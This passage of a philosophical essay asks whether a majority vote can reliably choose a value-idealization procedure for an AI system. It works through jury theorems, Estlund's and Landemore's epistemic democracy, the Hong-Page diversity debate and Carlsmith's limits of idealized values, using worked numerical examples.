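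The electorate has to be much larger, though. If one procedure were correct for everyone, 101 independent voters with competence 0.6 would choose it 98 percent of the time. If discussion suits only 60 percent of them, 101 voters choose it about two thirds of the time and 1,001 voters about 90 percent of the time. Reaching 98 percent takes roughly 2,500 voters, because the expected lead is one fifth as large and needs 25 times as many votes to be distinguished equally well from chance.

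A national electorate easily exceeds that number, but an influence shared by all voters can more easily reverse a small lead. Suppose a campaign makes every voter, whichever procedure suits her, 3 percentage points more likely to choose private study. Discussion's expected share falls from 52 to 49 percent, and it loses. If discussion were correct for everyone, the same campaign would reduce its expected share from 60 to 57 percent, and it would still win.

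The standard also depends on who can vote. Suppose discussion suits 51 members of a group of 101, and private study suits the other 50. If two people who need private study join, private study becomes the correct choice, by 52 to 51, although nothing has changed for the original members. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a moving target. Deciding who belongs to the electorate can therefore decide which procedure is correct. The standard is still not circular, because the facts about each voter hold before anyone votes.

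### When one group knows its interests better

The result changes if the two groups differ in how well they judge what suits them. Suppose discussion still suits 60 percent of voters, but each of them has only a 0.55 probability of recognizing this, while each of the other 40 percent has a 0.8 probability of recognizing that they need private study. Discussion then gets 33 percent of the vote from people it suits (0.6 × 0.55) and 8 percent from people it doesn't (0.4 × 0.2), so it loses with 41 percent.

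Every voter here is better than chance, and average competence is 0.65, higher than in the example where discussion won. Yet adding voters makes the result worse, with 101 voters choosing discussion only about one time in forty and a million practically never. So a large independent majority can't be trusted here just because every voter beats chance, although it could be in Condorcet's original setting.

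Miller gives the exact condition. Write *p*₁ for the competence of the larger group and *p*₂ for that of the smaller one, both above one half. The larger group can expect to win only if

$$\frac{q}{1-q}>\frac{p_2-\tfrac12}{p_1-\tfrac12}$$

The left side is the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's, which is 1.5 in this example. The right side is the minority's margin above chance divided by the majority's, or 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. The majority would have to outnumber the minority by more than six to one or raise its competence above 0.70. Miller concludes that the danger to a large electorate comes from unequal information rather than from low information in itself.

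Unequal competence of this kind seems quite likely in a vote on reflection. The people who most need discussion may be those who fail to notice their own mistakes, and they will probably also fail to notice that they need help finding them. People who reflect well alone may have years of evidence that they do. The bias could also run the other way, since a person who yields to social pressure may sincerely think that others have persuaded her, and so never realize that she needs to reflect alone. In either case, the trait that makes a procedure suitable for someone also makes it harder for her to see that it is. Ordinary referendums are less likely to have this feature, since standing to gain from a tax cut doesn't usually make people worse at noticing that they would gain.

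Miller also looked for evidence that majorities succeed when preferences conflict. Using American election surveys from 1984 and 1988, he simulated a referendum on each of several political issues, with respondents voting according to their own positions. He then simulated elections in which they chose between candidates according to where they thought the candidates stood. Many respondents misjudged the candidates' positions, yet the election results stayed close to the referendum results. This is fairly good evidence that errors about candidates cancel out. But the simulation took people's own positions as given, whereas voters on an idealization procedure would have the harder task of working out what suits them.

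It is also unclear why everyone should have the same procedure. In the first example, when a large electorate correctly chooses discussion, the choice suits 60 percent of people and leaves the other 40 percent with the wrong procedure. If each person chose for herself, the share who got the right one would equal average competence. Everyone in that example has competence 0.6, so individual choice would also serve 60 percent. In the second example, private study wins but suits only 40 percent, whereas 65 percent would have chosen correctly for themselves.

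A common procedure might still be worth having for other reasons. Discussion needs other people, and an AI system that serves a whole society may need values that its members have worked out together. These reasons don't come from the voter-specific theorem, which shows only that a majority can find out what suits most people if the groups are about equally good at judging.

### How much each voter stands to gain or lose

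Counting how many people a procedure suits doesn't measure how much it matters to them. Suppose discussion would benefit each of the 60 percent by one unit of welfare but harm each of the others by three, perhaps by weakening a religious commitment central to their lives. Per hundred people, discussion produces 60 units of gain and 120 units of loss. A perfectly competent majority would still choose it, because it is correct for most voters even though it is worse in total.

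The economist and mathematician Marcus Pivato works with this graded kind of correctness. Each option has a value for each person, and the best option collectively is the one with the greatest sum of values. This is the utilitarian standard if the values measure welfare, though the mathematics allows them to measure something else. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato 2013) shows that in a large population with certain statistical regularities, one can often identify an option that is best or nearly best by this standard. This holds even with very noisy data about how much each option is worth to each person and how one person's gains compare with another's. The idea, close to Condorcet's, is that errors that do not lean in any particular direction tend to average out.

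On Pivato's account, several familiar voting rules can do this. They include the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it; approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they find acceptable; and any rule that elects the option that beats every other head to head, whenever there is one. With only two procedures on the ballot, however, these rules all amount to majority rule, provided that each voter under approval voting approves only the procedure she prefers. The result then doesn't depend on whether someone would lose three units or one.

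With two options and voters who know what suits them, the majority's choice has the greater total value if the minority's total loss is less than the majority's total gain. For a 60 to 40 split, this means the minority's average loss must be less than 1.5 times the majority's average gain. That will often hold if how much people have at stake is unrelated to which side they are on. *Condorcet meets Bentham* (Pivato 2015) shows that, under certain plausible random processes for generating people's values, the majority's choice and the utilitarian one coincide with very high probability in a large population. The result depends on these statistical regularities, and one should not assume they hold when a religious minority would lose much more than anyone else would gain.

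Turnout might correct for this. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, an economic analysis of voluntary voting, starts from the same conflict between a nearly indifferent majority and a minority with strong preferences. It shows that when voting is voluntary and takes time or effort, turnout adjusts so that the majority result in a large election matches the utilitarian one. Suppose that turnout is proportional to what people have at stake, so that 10 percent of those who would gain from discussion vote and 30 percent of those who would lose from it do. Out of every hundred citizens, 6 then vote for discussion and 12 for private study. Private study wins by two to one, the same as the ratio of total losses to total gains from discussion.

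This works only if people know roughly how much they have at stake. Someone who doesn't realize that years of discussion would end her faith may think the vote hardly affects her and not vote. Errors about stakes average out when people are as likely to overestimate their stakes as to underestimate them, but people who underestimate how much reflection can change a person would all set their stakes too low. If the minority has the most to lose from such changes, its members will be the ones who don't vote.

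### Voters who answer different questions

Voters may also interpret the question differently. On a ballot that lists private study and group discussion, one person might vote for the procedure that would suit her and another for the one that would be best for the country. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff described this problem in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994).

Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) reports his figures, which carry over easily to reflection procedures. Suppose private study is in the interests of 40 percent of voters and discussion is in the interests of the other 60 percent. In both groups, 80 percent believe that discussion serves the common good and 20 percent believe that private study does. If everyone in the first group votes for their own interests and everyone in the second votes for what they think is the common good, private study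 gets all of the first group's votes and a fifth of the second's. It wins with 52 percent, even though it is in the interests of a minority and only a fifth of voters think it serves the common good.

The example is correct, but the failure comes from mistaken judgment rather than mixed motives, at least if the common good means whatever serves most people. By that definition, the fifth who voted for private study on public-spirited grounds were mistaken. Had they judged correctly, discussion would have won with 60 percent despite the mixed motives. Private study would also get 52 percent if everyone voted selfishly and a fifth of the larger group misjudged its own interests. Wolff's case then looks like another instance of Miller's unequal competence. The minority votes for its interests with probability 1 and the majority with probability 0.8, so the majority would need to be more than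 1.67 times as large as the minority (0.5 divided by 0.3) to win, and it is only 1.5 times as large.

Mixed motives do more damage when the two questions have different correct answers. Suppose discussion suits 60 percent of people, but private study would be better for society as a whole, perhaps because it preserves a wider range of moral views. If nobody makes a mistake, everyone who considers society votes for private study, and 60 percent of those who consider only themselves vote for discussion. Discussion then wins only if more than five sixths of the electorate vote on what suits them personally. The outcome depends on how many people read the ballot each way, and the result alone would not show which question the public had answered.

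It would help if the ballot stated whether voters should consider themselves or everyone, since the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that political decisions often suffer less from a lack of correct answers than from ambiguity about the question. Choosing between the two is harder. People probably know more about what suits them than about what suits strangers, and their errors about themselves may have fewer causes in common. But if competence is 0.6 on both questions, discussion, the correct answer, gets an expected 60 percent of the vote when people are asked which procedure suits most voters, and only 52 percent when they are asked which suits them. Because discussion suits only 60 percent of voters, the personal question can never give it an expected share above 60 percent if both groups are equally competent and do at least as well as chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the choice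 between personal and collective judgments as an open question for epistemic democracy in general.

A ballot might also be unable to separate the two questions. Odora (2024), in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, models elections in which one option is correct for everybody in some circumstances, voters' interests conflict in others, and nobody knows which circumstances they are in. Votes on reflection procedures could easily be like this. Long group discussion might make nearly everyone conform, in which case private study is better for all, or its effects might vary from person to person. A voter who knows that she enjoys arguing has evidence about how discussion would affect her, but hardly any about whether it makes nearly everyone conform.

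### Uncertainty about whether there is a fact to find

The most direct challenge to using a jury theorem here comes from Steingrüber and Baum's *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025). They compare democratic ways of choosing the norms an AI system should follow with epistocratic ones, which leave the choice to people judged to know best. In their view, uncertainty motivates the democratic approach. Reasonable people disagree about what ought to be done, and also about whether there is any truth on the matter, whether it is the same for everyone, and whether anyone can reliably find it. If we were certain which norms were right, we could justify imposing them by showing that they were right. Since we aren't, the democratic approach instead justifies them politically, on the grounds that the people affected had a say.

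A democrat who then appeals to Condorcet's theorem must assume there is a normative fact for voters to track. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that this assumption might be in tension with the uncertainty that led to the vote. If we hold a referendum to choose between private study and group discussion because we doubt that either is objectively correct, it looks odd to praise the referendum for probably finding the objectively correct one.

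The best reply is that being uncertain whether there is a correct procedure is different from denying that there is one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that one of the two procedures is correct, and that if one is, the vote would choose it 70 percent of the time. She should then expect the vote to choose correctly with probability 0.35 and incorrectly with probability 0.15, with a 0.5 probability that there is no correct answer. A coin toss would be right and wrong with probability 0.25 each. She can therefore value the vote for its accuracy if there is a correct procedure, and still value it for its fairness if there isn't. The two justifications can consistently support the same referendum, although the more she doubts that there is a correct procedure, the less support the first one provides.

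The defender can also choose a less demanding fact. Someone who is unsure about moral realism may be quite sure that her society has an existing standard for good reflection, or that private study suits some people better than others. Steingrüber and Baum discuss the related argument that people know better than experts what is good for them. This argument doesn't need an objective truth shared by everyone, but they reply that its defenders still have to deal with cases in which people seem to vote against their own interests. Miller's inequality makes this worry more precise because it takes into account which people do so and how often.

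This reply removes the apparent contradiction but leaves two of their concerns in place. First, if nobody can reliably identify the correct procedure, voters' competence is close to one half, and the existence of a fact about which procedure is correct helps little. Second, the theorem also supports relying on experts, because on Condorcet's assumptions a small group of fairly good judges can be as accurate as a huge group of barely competent ones. Both experts and the public could track a process-independent fact, so anyone who defends democracy on grounds of accuracy has to show that the public would track it at least as well as experts would.

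## Estlund and Landemore on presuming that voters are competent

Miller could check his students' answers against a key, but there is no key for a vote on idealization procedures, so anyone who defends the vote as accurate has to presume something about how competent the voters are. The philosopher David Estlund thinks we can't presume enough competence to apply the jury theorem, and his own defense of democracy presumes less. The political theorist Hélène Landemore is more optimistic. She argues that large and varied groups decide well even when their members are individually unremarkable.

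### Estlund's doubts about the jury theorem

Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) summarizes the argument of his book *Democratic Authority* (2008). He points out that many political choices have more than two options, and that choosing well between two finalists achieves little if the best option never reached the ballot. Voters must also beat chance by a reasonable margin. Estlund imagines 1,000 people who are each right 51 percent of the time and calls a correct majority almost certain. The probability is only about 0.73, so voters need a larger margin than he suggests.

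Estlund's most important objection is that voters may do worse than chance. This can easily happen because a person judges many questions by the same system of beliefs. In a society with systematically racist beliefs, voters could be wrong on nearly every question about race, whereas a coin flip would be right about half the time. Beliefs about reflection could be just as systematic. Someone who wrongly thinks that sincere convictions come only from within will apply that idea whenever she compares studying alone with talking to others, so her mistakes will all favor studying alone.

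Estlund's book also raises the disjunction problem, which is that what counts as better than random depends on how the ballot divides the options. Group discussion could mean small groups, large assemblies or an exchange of letters. With private study, that makes four procedures, and a person who picked one at random would choose private study with probability 0.25. Suppose that private study is correct, and that each voter favors it with probability 0.30, which is better than chance, and is equally likely to favor each kind of discussion. In a large electorate, private study would win a four-way plurality vote with 30 percent, against about 23 percent for each rival. But if the ballot offers only private study and discussion, the same voters will choose discussion by 70 to 30.

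These voters do better than guessing among four options but not between two, so it isn't enough to say that people surely do better than guessing. A defender of the vote could insist on the four-way ballot, but someone else might then list reading, writing and meditation separately, which would split the vote for private study. It is hard to say which list is the natural one.

### Authority without high accuracy

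Estlund still thinks that democracy must have some tendency to get things right, because fairness alone can't explain why people should obey its decisions. Settling every issue by lottery would be just as fair as voting, since no citizen would have any influence on the result, and it would save the cost of campaigns. Most people would object to this, and Estlund thinks they would do so because they expect people's views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

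Estlund takes the criminal trial as his model. A jailer who believes the jury convicted an innocent man still shouldn't unlock the cell, and a neighbor who believes it acquitted a guilty one shouldn't punish him privately. The verdict binds them both even if it is mistaken. But it would hardly bind anyone if the court had chosen it at random. Evidence, cross-examination and deliberation give trials a real tendency to convict only the guilty, which is part of why even wrong verdicts have authority.

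Estlund calls the corresponding view of democracy epistemic proceduralism. On this view, democratic laws have authority because the procedure that produces them does better than chance and is the most accurate of those that all qualified points of view can accept. Some points of view don't qualify, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others. But a view can qualify without being true. Even if the pope knows God's will, Estlund says, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

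By this standard, the vote between private study and group discussion does not have to be very accurate. A coin toss would pick the correct procedure half the time, so a vote that was right 60 or 70 percent of the time could have authority if no acceptable alternative did better. This holds even if the vote's accuracy has a limit below certainty, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem. Estlund is also not much troubled by surveys that find voters ignorant of basic political facts. He notes that parents do badly on questionnaires about health and education, and we don't conclude that they can't raise children.

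However, qualified people must also be able to agree that the vote is more accurate than a coin flip, which is harder when the vote is about how to reflect. Estlund expects democracy to get its accuracy mainly from discussion. A voter may favor private study because she thinks discussion makes people conform, and she will then doubt that discussion during the campaign improves the vote. She could still accept a weaker claim, that a few months of debate followed by a secret ballot help people judge, while years of immersion distort their values. Estlund's theory requires at least that much agreement, which may not exist.

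The source of authority is also a problem. Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund relies on what he calls normative consent. If it would be wrong for you to refuse consent to an authority, that authority binds you as though you had consented. He argues that it would be wrong to refuse consent to a decent system of criminal courts. But he applies the idea only to authority, not to coercion or other invasive acts. Putting someone through years of compulsory discussion would surely be invasive. It might not be invasive for an AI to predict what she would value after such discussion and act on the prediction, but it is still unclear why she would be wrong to refuse consent.

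Estlund also gives dissent an important role, because it lets the public discover and correct its errors over time. Modest accuracy is easier to accept when a society can try again, as when voters repeal a tax law that disappoints them. But if a bad idealization procedure changes what the voters (or an AI acting for them) value, nobody may be disappointed enough to repeal it.

### Landemore on average competence and errors that cancel

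In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore defends a stronger claim than Estlund's, that an inclusive democracy tends to make better decisions than a small group of able people. Part of her case rests on the jury theorem, which doesn't require every voter to be competent. Hawthorne's *Voting in Search of the Public Good* proves versions that need only the average competence to be a little above chance. If a third of voters are right with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.4, average competence is about 0.53, so the majority in a large electorate of independent voters will almost certainly be right, even though most voters do worse than chance. As with Condorcet's original theorem, the majority tends to be wrong when competence is below chance. Hawthorne presents these results as showing how good democracy could be, rather than how good it is.

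Landemore also appeals to the so-called miracle of aggregation. Suppose that 2 percent of voters know the correct answer and everyone else votes at random. The random votes split about evenly, so the informed 2 percent bring the expected share of correct votes to 51 percent, which is enough to make a very large electorate reliable.

This works only if the uninformed votes split evenly. If the uninformed are right 48 percent of the time, the expected share of correct votes falls to about 49 percent, and the majority in a large electorate will almost always be wrong. Even if a tenth of the electorate knew the answer, the rest would outvote them if they were right less than about 44 percent of the time.

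The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' errors are lopsided. He compares the American public's opinions about the economy with those of professional economists and finds that the public leans in consistent directions, for example by underrating the benefits of markets and foreign trade. Economists might also be biased, so Caplan adjusts for differences such as income and ideology, and much of the gap remains. Whether or not he is right about economics, his method needs a group whose opinions can serve as a benchmark, and such a group would be hard to find for idealization.

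Some errors about idealization would probably cancel out. If some people vote for discussion because they enjoy company, and about as many vote for private study because they don't, their votes offset each other. But other errors would follow majority opinion. Suppose 70 percent of the public thinks the suffering of farm animals counts for little. They may expect discussion groups drawn from the public to preserve that view, since its supporters will usually outnumber its critics, and the other 30 percent may fear discussion for the same reason. If everyone votes to protect her present values, discussion wins with 70 percent of the vote, regardless of which procedure is better.

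### How likely competence is before any evidence

Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, studies how likely an electorate is to be competent when we know nothing about its voters. He treats each voter's competence as a number drawn independently from a distribution with a mean of one half, so that the starting assumption favors neither competence nor incompetence. He proves that Condorcet's conclusion then fails with probability 1, meaning that the electorate's chance of being right almost certainly does not approach 1 as the electorate grows.

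This doesn't mean that majorities will be wrong. If each voter's competence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average competence of *n* voters will typically differ from one half by about 0.29/√*n*, while luck in the voting will typically move the share of correct votes by about 0.41/√*n*. Both numbers shrink at the same rate, so adding voters doesn't make the first larger relative to the second. About two thirds of such electorates have between a 24 and a 76 percent chance of being right, whether they have a thousand voters or ten million.

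Condorcet's conclusion holds with probability 1 if the mean of the distribution is even slightly above one half, but large majorities are almost always wrong if it is slightly below. Romaniega Sancho's negative result therefore depends on setting the mean at exactly one half. Ignorance about voters' competence doesn't require this, since we might instead be unsure what the mean is. He notes that if all voters have the same competence, and it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, Condorcet's conclusion holds with probability one half.

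The second picture fits a vote on idealization better, because a shared culture or campaign could push everyone's competence up or down together. Then a large electorate is about as likely to be almost always wrong as almost always right. That is better than a probability of zero, but it gives no reason to prefer the vote to a coin toss. Romaniega Sancho is right that a defender of majority rule needs some positive evidence of competence.

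### The diversity prediction theorem

Landemore relies most on cognitive diversity, which she defines as differences in the models people use to understand the world and make predictions. She draws on two results by Lu Hong and Scott Page. The simpler one, the diversity prediction theorem, is about numerical guesses.

Suppose three people estimate how many of a person's mistaken beliefs a year of group discussion would correct. The true number is 10, and they guess 6, 9 and 18. Their average guess is 11, which misses by 1, so the squared group error is 1. The individual guesses miss by 4, 1 and 8, so the average squared individual error is (16 + 1 + 64)/3 = 27. Diversity is the average squared distance between the guesses and their average of 11, which is (25 + 4 + 49)/3 = 26. By the theorem, the squared group error equals the average squared individual error minus diversity, and here 1 =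 27 − 26.

In general, if person *i* guesses *s*ᵢ, the average guess is *c* and the true value is *θ*, then

$$(c-\theta)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

This holds because each person's error is the gap between her guess and the group's average plus the gap between the group's average and the truth. When we square and average the errors, the cross terms cancel because the guesses above the group's average balance those below it. The squared group error therefore can't exceed the average squared individual error.

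In one of her later papers, Landemore concludes that an extra unit of diversity reduces the collective error as much as an extra unit of average ability does. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls this a serious mathematical mistake, because both terms depend on the same guesses and a change to one will usually change the other. Changing a single guess in the example shows what he means:

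| Guesses | Group's average | Average individual error | Diversity | Squared group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 9, 18 | 11 | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| 3, 9, 18 | 10 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| 6, 9, 24 | 13 | 71 | 62 | 9 |

Lowering the guess of 6 to 3 and raising the guess of 18 to 24 both make the group more diverse, but the first makes the group more accurate because it balances the high guess, while the second makes it less accurate. Landemore's claim is correct if average individual error stays fixed while diversity rises, but inviting people who think differently is not enough to keep that error fixed.

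The theorem is even less useful for a vote between two procedures. If a correct vote scores 1, a wrong vote scores 0, and 40 percent of people vote correctly, the group's average is 0.4. Its squared error is then 0.36, which equals the average individual squared error (0.6) minus the diversity (0.24). The group's error is smaller than the average individual error, as the theorem implies, even though the majority has chosen the wrong procedure.

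### The Hong–Page theorem and its critics

The result that Page calls "diversity trumps ability" concerns people who take turns improving a solution. In an example adapted from Romaniega, three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, revise a plan for reflection. The plan has four possible versions, from A (worst) to D (best), and the table shows what each person would turn each version into.

| Starting version | Value | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
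|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

If all four starting points are equally likely, Ana reaches an average value of 0.75, while Ben and Chloe each average about 0.69. But Ana gets stuck at version B. Ben can move from B to C, and Ana can then move from C to D, so together they always reach D. A second Ana would not help, because she would get stuck at B too.

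By the theorem's own measure, average value, Romaniega is mistaken in saying that a group without Ana cannot outperform her in this example. Ben and Chloe together turn A and B into C, which gives them an average of about 0.81 against Ana's 0.75. Two weaker people can therefore beat a stronger one when their abilities complement each other. Unlike Ana, though, Ben and Chloe never turn C into D.

The general theorem rests on these assumptions:

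- Everyone ranks the possible solutions in the same way, with no ties, and one solution is best.
- Nobody ever makes a solution worse, and repeating one's own step changes nothing.
- Nobody reaches the best solution from every starting point, and one person is the best on average.
- Whenever a solution falls short of the best, someone in the pool can improve it.
- People take turns until nobody can make a further improvement.
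- The pool contains unlimited identical copies of each person.

If the theorem's conditions hold, then for some group sizes a randomly drawn group will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a larger random draw.

*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson 2014) explains the proof with a die. Each throw picks one of six people, of whom person 1 is the best. Fifty throws pick the random group, which will almost certainly contain all six people. The expert group is the best fifty picks from 10,000 throws. Person 1 will come up more than fifty times, so the expert group is fifty copies of her. The random group always finds the best solution because its members can get each other unstuck, while the fifty copies sometimes fail to find it. The theorem's assumptions imply that a hundred Einsteins are no better than one, but Landemore takes the theorem to favor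 a varied random group over a group of Einsteins.

Thompson also found that the theorem was false as Hong and Page first stated it, because they had not ruled out ties. People could switch back and forth between two equally good solutions without ever improving on them. Page replied that his book requires some people to be able to find a better solution whenever the current one isn't the best. Romaniega objects that the condition printed in the book is weaker. Either the stronger condition or a ban on ties repairs the theorem, so this part of the dispute matters little. Thompson's more damaging point is that the repaired theorem adds almost nothing to its assumptions. It compares a group that can always succeed with the equivalent of one person who can't, and it doesn't apply to the choice between hiring twenty varied applicants and hiring the twenty with the highest scores.

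Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation that does compare distinct individuals. Each of 6,840 search programs looks for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle by checking three fixed distances ahead, each between 1 and 20 places. Ten programs chosen at random did better as a group than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but attributes it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. The groups she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random group.

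Her test is weaker than it looks, because their measure only counts the positions at which two lists of distances differ. It gives the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 the maximum score, although both programs check the same three distances and so neither can find a higher value where the other is stuck. The number of different distances a group checks seems more relevant, because a group stops only where none of its distances leads to a higher value. In the lists Thompson prints, the ten best programs from her run check only 10 different distances between them, while her sample of ten random programs checks 19 of the possible 20, so the random group has far fewer places to get stuck. The philosopher Daniel Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), also defends the diversity explanation against Thompson and argues that we need to be clearer about how to measure diversity.

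A later paper on these models, *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, gives a similar explanation, that diverse groups search in more directions while the best individual searchers tend to use similar methods. It adds that random groups are more diverse in this sense only under certain conditions, including that the problem has enough misleading local peaks and that there are many possible methods. The simulation is therefore modest evidence that variety can matter more than individual skill in some search problems, and the theorem adds very little to that evidence.

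Romaniega constructs a rival theorem in which ability trumps diversity. One group has limited diversity but never makes a solution worse. The other is highly diverse, but one member makes one solution worse, and the discussion ends if somebody immediately reverses someone else's change. The able group always reaches the best solution, while the diverse group sometimes stops before reaching it. This theorem is as artificial as Hong and Page's, and Romaniega claims no social relevance for it, but it shows how much their result depends on the assumption that nobody makes a solution worse. He also points out that, under Hong and Page's assumptions, a large enough random group always ends in unanimous agreement on the best answer, whereas Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely ends in agreement.

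### Whether a diverse public would cover more considerations

Landemore adds a practical argument for including everyone. Politics raises problems that nobody can foresee, so we can't know in advance whose perspective will be needed. The easiest way to get the right mix of perspectives is therefore to let everyone take part.

Of the Hong–Page assumptions, the shared ranking fails most clearly when people choose an idealization procedure. Ana, Ben and Chloe all agree that version C is better than version B, so each welcomes the others' improvements. But people choosing between private study and group discussion may disagree about what counts as an improvement. One person thinks a procedure that weakens religious convictions has corrected a mistake, and another thinks it has destroyed something valuable. If each revises the plan to suit her own ranking, they will undo each other's work, and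 a more diverse group may have more of these conflicts.

They may also fail to recognize a good answer when someone offers it. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group size, concludes that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose solutions are hard to show to be right. Choosing how to form one's values is surely such a problem. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more than ability when people estimate quantities and less when they solve difficult technical problems. For other decisions, it was often unclear which matters more.

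Landemore's practical argument has some force even without the theorem. Former monks know about long solitude, and people who left a religion after years of argument know something about how debate changes a person. Suppose one citizen in a thousand knows an important fact about reflection. A committee of 12 randomly chosen citizens has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, and a randomly chosen group of 5,000 has more than a 99 percent chance.

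If one voter knows something the others don't, her vote alone is unlikely to make that knowledge affect the result, because one vote in a thousand almost never changes the outcome. She has to tell the others, and they have to see that it matters. Cognitive diversity is therefore a better argument for consulting widely before the vote than for giving everyone a vote. Even the consultation needn't include everyone, since a few thousand people chosen at random would supply nearly as many perspectives as the whole country. Landemore favors replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones.

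### Who could claim expertise in other people's values

If accuracy is what matters, it may seem better to leave the choice to those who know most. In the mildest form of epistocracy, everyone votes but some votes count for more. Romaniega Sancho gives an example with two experts, who are each right 90 percent of the time, and three other voters, who are each right 60 percent of the time. Simple majority rule is right about 88 percent of the time, slightly less often than a single expert. But if each expert's vote counts three times as much as each other voter's, the group is right about 93 percent of the time. The experts decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. He proposes a system in which every vote counts for at least one and better-informed votes count for more. He shows that with fairly accurate weights, the group can be likely to choose correctly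 even if its average competence is below chance.

Landemore has argued against epistocracy in a debate with the philosopher Jason Brennan. She says deliberation filters out bad reasoning, so one more uninformed participant can delay the conclusion but won't spoil it. Romaniega replies that she assumes this filtering works. If some participants make proposals worse and the others fail to notice, including everyone can lower the quality of the decision. He suggests that her argument, once corrected, would favor including everyone above some threshold of ability.

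Estlund's objection doesn't depend on who is right about this. He grants that some people know better than others what should be done, and even that they might be more accurate than any democratic procedure. But he calls the inference that they should therefore rule the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor needs a patient's consent to operate, however expert she is. Most people have never consented to rule by experts, and qualified points of view will differ on who the experts are. In an earlier paper, *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, he likewise holds that a procedure's tendency to find better decisions counts in its favor, but that no citizen has to defer to another's expertise.

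The objection is especially strong for idealization, because whom people trust as experts will depend on which procedure they favor. Those who favor private study will tend to trust solitary scholars and contemplatives, while those who favor discussion will trust mediators or experienced teachers. Appointing either group would come close to deciding the question in advance. Appointing moral philosophers might not avoid this problem, since they are professionally attached to argument. Experiments also give some reason to doubt that their training protects their judgments from ordinary biases.

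It is also hard to see what would prove someone's expertise in idealization. Patients can usually tell whether a treatment has relieved their pain, whatever they think of the doctor's methods. An expert in idealization would have to show that people ended up with better values, and anyone who rejects those values will reject the proof. Accurate weights can improve a vote, as in the five-voter example, but someone has to know how much weight each voter deserves. If the judges of expertise mistakenly give more weight to people who agree with them, the vote will mostly repeat the judges' opinion.

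Narrower claims to expertise are more plausible. A psychologist may know how often people change their answers under social pressure, and a teacher may know how often students working alone fail to notice an error. These facts are relevant to which procedure is better, but they don't settle how much losing a conviction matters compared with correcting a mistake. Estlund's theory lets citizens form their opinions using whatever sources they think best, so voters could learn from such experts and still decide for themselves.

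## Whether people can judge a procedure they have not been through

The vote looks circular because voters have to judge private study and group discussion using values and habits of thought that either procedure might correct. People who call it circular may be making any of three objections, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

### Three kinds of circularity

If the right procedure for a person is the one her present attitudes favor, she can hardly choose wrongly, and the vote only measures what people favor. She can be mistaken only about facts, for example if she wants her errors caught and wrongly believes that she catches more of them alone. This standard, like any other based on present preferences, also defeats the purpose of idealizing.

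Suppose instead that the right procedure for a voter is the one she would favor after idealization. This allows her to be wrong now, but we have to say which idealization we mean. If we mean private study, we have already answered the question she is voting on. If we mean whichever procedure her idealized self would pick, we have to ask how that self was idealized, and so on without end.

According to the third objection, even if an independent fact makes one procedure correct, such as a moral truth or a standard that society already accepts, voters have to look for this fact with the same faculties that need correcting. Similarly, a man with poor eyesight may choose a good optician, but his eyesight makes it harder for him to read the reviews. The objection is about how reliable voters are, not about circularity by definition, so only evidence about their reliability can answer it.

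### Carlsmith's three ways of fixing the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores the first two problems in detail in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He discusses the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of her would value. On this view, no correct values exist independently of the idealization procedure, so nobody can defend a procedure by saying that it finds them more often. Something else has to make a procedure the right one, and Carlsmith considers three candidates.

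A procedure might be right whatever anyone thinks of it, and the most plausible procedure of this kind gives the person full information. But a being that knew everything relevant would need a mind far beyond any human's. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, can't explain why, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether his enlarged self has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. Full information also leaves conflicts between values unresolved. Someone who knows every fact must still decide how far to trust a neat moral theory when it clashes with her intuitions, and she might decide differently depending on the order in which she learned the facts.

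Full information does not help voters choose in the running example, because private study and group discussion are both well informed by definition. Voters have to choose between them on other grounds, such as how hard other people should be able to press an objection.

A person's actual attitudes might instead determine which reflection procedure is right for her, as they partly do in Yudkowsky's phrase about "the people we wished we were". However, people's wishes about reflection conflict just as their other wishes do. Someone may want to be open to criticism and also want to stay true to herself. It is also unclear why wishes about reflection should be decisive. If a woman wants her colleague to fail and wishes she didn't, she has two desires, and it takes further argument to show that the second should take priority. And if nothing can overrule her wishes about reflection, she can never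 find out that she chose a bad procedure, yet people do seem to find this out. A person who learns that her favorite method of reflection would make her stop caring about her friends may reasonably conclude that the method is flawed.

That leaves her idealized attitudes, which lead to the regress. Carlsmith considers stopping it by naming one very thorough process, such as ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years while other copies check each step. But he wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years. Any stopping point seems arbitrary, because a longer process might have caught a mistake.

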